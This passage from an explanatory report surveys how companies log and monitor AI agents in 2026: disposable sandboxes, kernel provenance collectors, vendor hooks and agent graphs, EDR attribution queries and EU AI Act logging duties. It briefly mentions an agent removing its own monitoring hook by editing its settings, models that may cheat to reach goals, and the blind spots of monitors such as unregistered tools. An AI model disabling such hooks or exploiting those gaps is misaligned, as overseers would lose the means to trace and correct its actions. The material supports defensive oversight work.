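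For coding work, a company can run the agent in a sandbox (a temporary container or virtual machine) and delete the sandbox afterwards, so nobody has to undo the changes inside it. The company only has to check what leaves the sandbox, such as code changes or network requests, and existing tools can record both.

The weakness of disposable sandboxes is that deleting one also deletes the evidence of what the agent did. If someone finds a backdoor in the finished code a month later, investigators may want to know which web page or package the agent had read before writing it. A provenance graph saved outside the sandbox could show this. Provenance is also easier to capture in a sandbox, because it runs only one task for a short time. But a full copy of the sandbox might be just as useful, and many teams would probably just remove the faulty code and start again.

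Agents on employees' own computers are harder to throw away, and some come with a virtual machine. Corde told Alspach that people who install Claude, Anthropic's assistant, get a full virtual machine on their device. A collector in the computer's kernel would record little of what programs do inside the virtual machine, because those programs use a separate kernel. Recording that activity would require a second collector inside the virtual machine.

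On a hosted platform, the customer may not be able to install a collector. Loading an eBPF program normally requires administrator rights over the kernel, which a provider will not give to a customer who shares that kernel with others. The provider could run the collector and pass on the records, as CamFlow's designers had hoped. But it would then bear the cost of collecting records that its customers need to investigate their own mistakes, so it would probably have to charge them for the service.

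### What companies deployed in 2026

Security vendors introduced several products for agents within two months. CrowdStrike announced Falcon Guardian on 1 September. On 19 October, Palo Alto Networks announced Cortex XDR One, which combines endpoint detection with security for agents (Frontier, *Palo Alto Networks Unveils Cortex XDR One*, 2026). Two days later, SentinelOne opened its Agentic Detection and Response product to early users (EconoTimes, *SentinelOne Opens AI Agent Detection Product to Early Access*, 2026).

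Microsoft also announced new controls on 19 October. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presented them as a way to contain the risk from agents. Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft Security, went further and said frontier models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin. According to KIberblick's *Microsoft* (2026), she meant that the models are trained to reach goals, may cheat to do so and don't know a company's rules, not that they are malicious. Defender, Microsoft's endpoint product, could by then recognise 60 kinds of agent on employees' computers, but some of the other announced features were much less mature.

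Several of these products get part of their information from the agent itself, through hooks. At a hook, the agent pauses and passes details of its next step to another program, which can allow or block it. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* describes adding a hook to Claude Code by pasting a few lines into its settings file, which is far easier than installing CamFlow's kernel. But hooks work only with agents whose developers provide them, and an agent that can edit its own settings might remove the hook unless the company protects the file.

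Microsoft supports hooks in two local agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. When Defender detects hidden instructions in what the agent reads, it raises an alert with a process tree. Appel explains that Defender checks certain decision points instead of continuously monitoring the whole agent process, to limit the effect on performance. The managers expressed the same preference for low overhead in 2023.

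Microsoft Defender records the activities, risky behaviour and blocked actions of agents that run in Microsoft's online services, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365*. Trent notes that this protection covers only tool calls that pass through a Microsoft service or tools the customer has registered. Defender's records are application-level event logs, and they omit an agent's use of unregistered tools.

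CrowdStrike comes closest to selling a provenance graph. Its Falcon Guardian combines hooks and network inspection with the company's existing endpoint sensor. In its launch announcement, CrowdStrike promises a causal chain from the user's prompt through each tool call to "every downstream system action". It says the product's Agent Graph links the agent's activity with accounts, tools, resources and later events. Corde told Alspach that SentinelOne's product can similarly trace a request from the prompt to every activity that followed, including changes to the file system.

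The mail program in the payroll example is a useful test of these claims because only the summary file connects it to the agent. To capture that connection, a product has to record the mail program reading the file. CrowdStrike's ordinary sensor apparently has no event for reading a file, and neither vendor lists the nodes and edges in its graph. Agent Graph may be a provenance graph of what an agent did directly, but there is no evidence that it covers the whole system.

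Some security teams have tried to get the same links from the EDR data they already have. *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026), from the consultancy Security Risk Advisors, offers six queries for Defender's data, meant to distinguish a person's actions from those of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. The queries start from processes that clearly belong to the agent and follow the process tree. For actions that another program performed on the agent's behalf, they look for activity at about the same time. An action by the agent's own program scores between 90 and 100 for the likelihood that the agent was responsible.

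In an earlier article, *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About*, the consultancy concluded that existing EDR data is good enough for this, "with caveats". Matching by time has the same weakness here as in the research tracers, because a clerk may be working in one window while her agent works in another. But the queries cost a Defender customer almost nothing to try. A vendor of a full provenance graph would have to persuade that customer to pay for a product that handles the cases the queries get wrong.

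The AI laboratories mainly supply records from inside their own products, through tools such as Claude Code's hooks and Claude's Compliance API, which lets a company retrieve its employees' Claude activity. In May 2026 CrowdStrike began importing these activity records into Falcon, where analysts could see them beside other security data. The records can show what an employee asked for, but not what a script on her laptop later did to a file. Among cloud providers, Alibaba Cloud's service is still the closest to kernel-level recording, and it mainly counts tokens.

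Customers seem to want fairly basic information first. Corde told Alspach that many ask simply for visibility, which he compared to the early days of cloud computing, when companies wanted to know what their staff were doing there. CrowdStrike has a large market for this. It says its sensors detect nearly 160 million installed copies of AI applications, though not all are agents. The three customers CrowdStrike quotes on the Guardian page talk about sensitive prompts, private data and appropriate use. None mentions tracing a file or undoing an agent's work. CrowdStrike presumably chose these quotations to sell the product because it expects other buyers to share the same concerns.

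Data volume remains a problem. CrowdStrike writes that agents generate "orders of magnitude" more records than people or traditional applications, and warns that sending those records to another company's log system could become very expensive. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in saying this, since it sells a log system and includes storage for Guardian's records. But if the claim is even roughly right, vendors will have a strong incentive to keep filtering out reads and writes.

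Agents have therefore created commercial demand for one thing provenance offers, the link between a request and its effects. This is a change since 2019, but vendors have met much of the demand by adding the agent's own records to sensors that customers already run. Companies therefore still have little reason to install a separate whole-system collector.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

A law could create demand that customers would not have on their own. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that decides on promotions or evaluates employees' performance would probably be high-risk, while one that only adds up a payroll probably would not.

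Three articles deal with the logs:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its sale, and to monitoring its operation.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs that are under its control. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.
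- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, again only for logs under its control. The deployer must also monitor the system's operation.

None of these articles mentions a provenance graph, the operating system or individual file accesses. Article 12 specifies log contents in detail for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. Its logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. An application can record all of this without kernel support.

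Good application logs would therefore probably satisfy Article 12 for most systems. The difficult case is again an agent with a general command line. Suppose an agent that ranks job applicants writes and runs its own script, and an error in the script drops every applicant whose name contains an accent. A log that holds only the command may not be enough to identify the risk. Kernel capture could show which files the script read and wrote, but not why certain names disappeared. A provider could address this more directly by saving the script with its input and output, or by not giving the agent a command line.

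Article 26 also limits the demand because it covers only logs "under its control." A company that uses a hosted agent has to keep the logs it controls, but the article does not require it to obtain kernel records from the hosting provider. Article 12 does not expressly require logs that reveal tampering, although detecting tampering is one of the better reasons to record an agent from outside its framework.

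The six-month minimum retention period is longer than current practice. Neither Alibaba Cloud's agent service nor the leading EDR products of 2020 kept records for more than about a week, so a deployer that relied on such a product for its legal records would have to copy them elsewhere. Six months of whole-system provenance would take up about 1 TB per machine at the compressed rate estimated above, or about 84 GB if the deployer recorded only two hours of agent activity a day. Application logs would normally be much smaller, which makes them more attractive the longer a company has to keep its records.

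These duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had taken effect on 27 July. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Some companies may have bought logging products early to prepare, but no legal deadline forced them to in 2026. Once the duties apply, a company with a high-risk agent can probably meet them with a well-designed application log and enough storage to keep it for six months.
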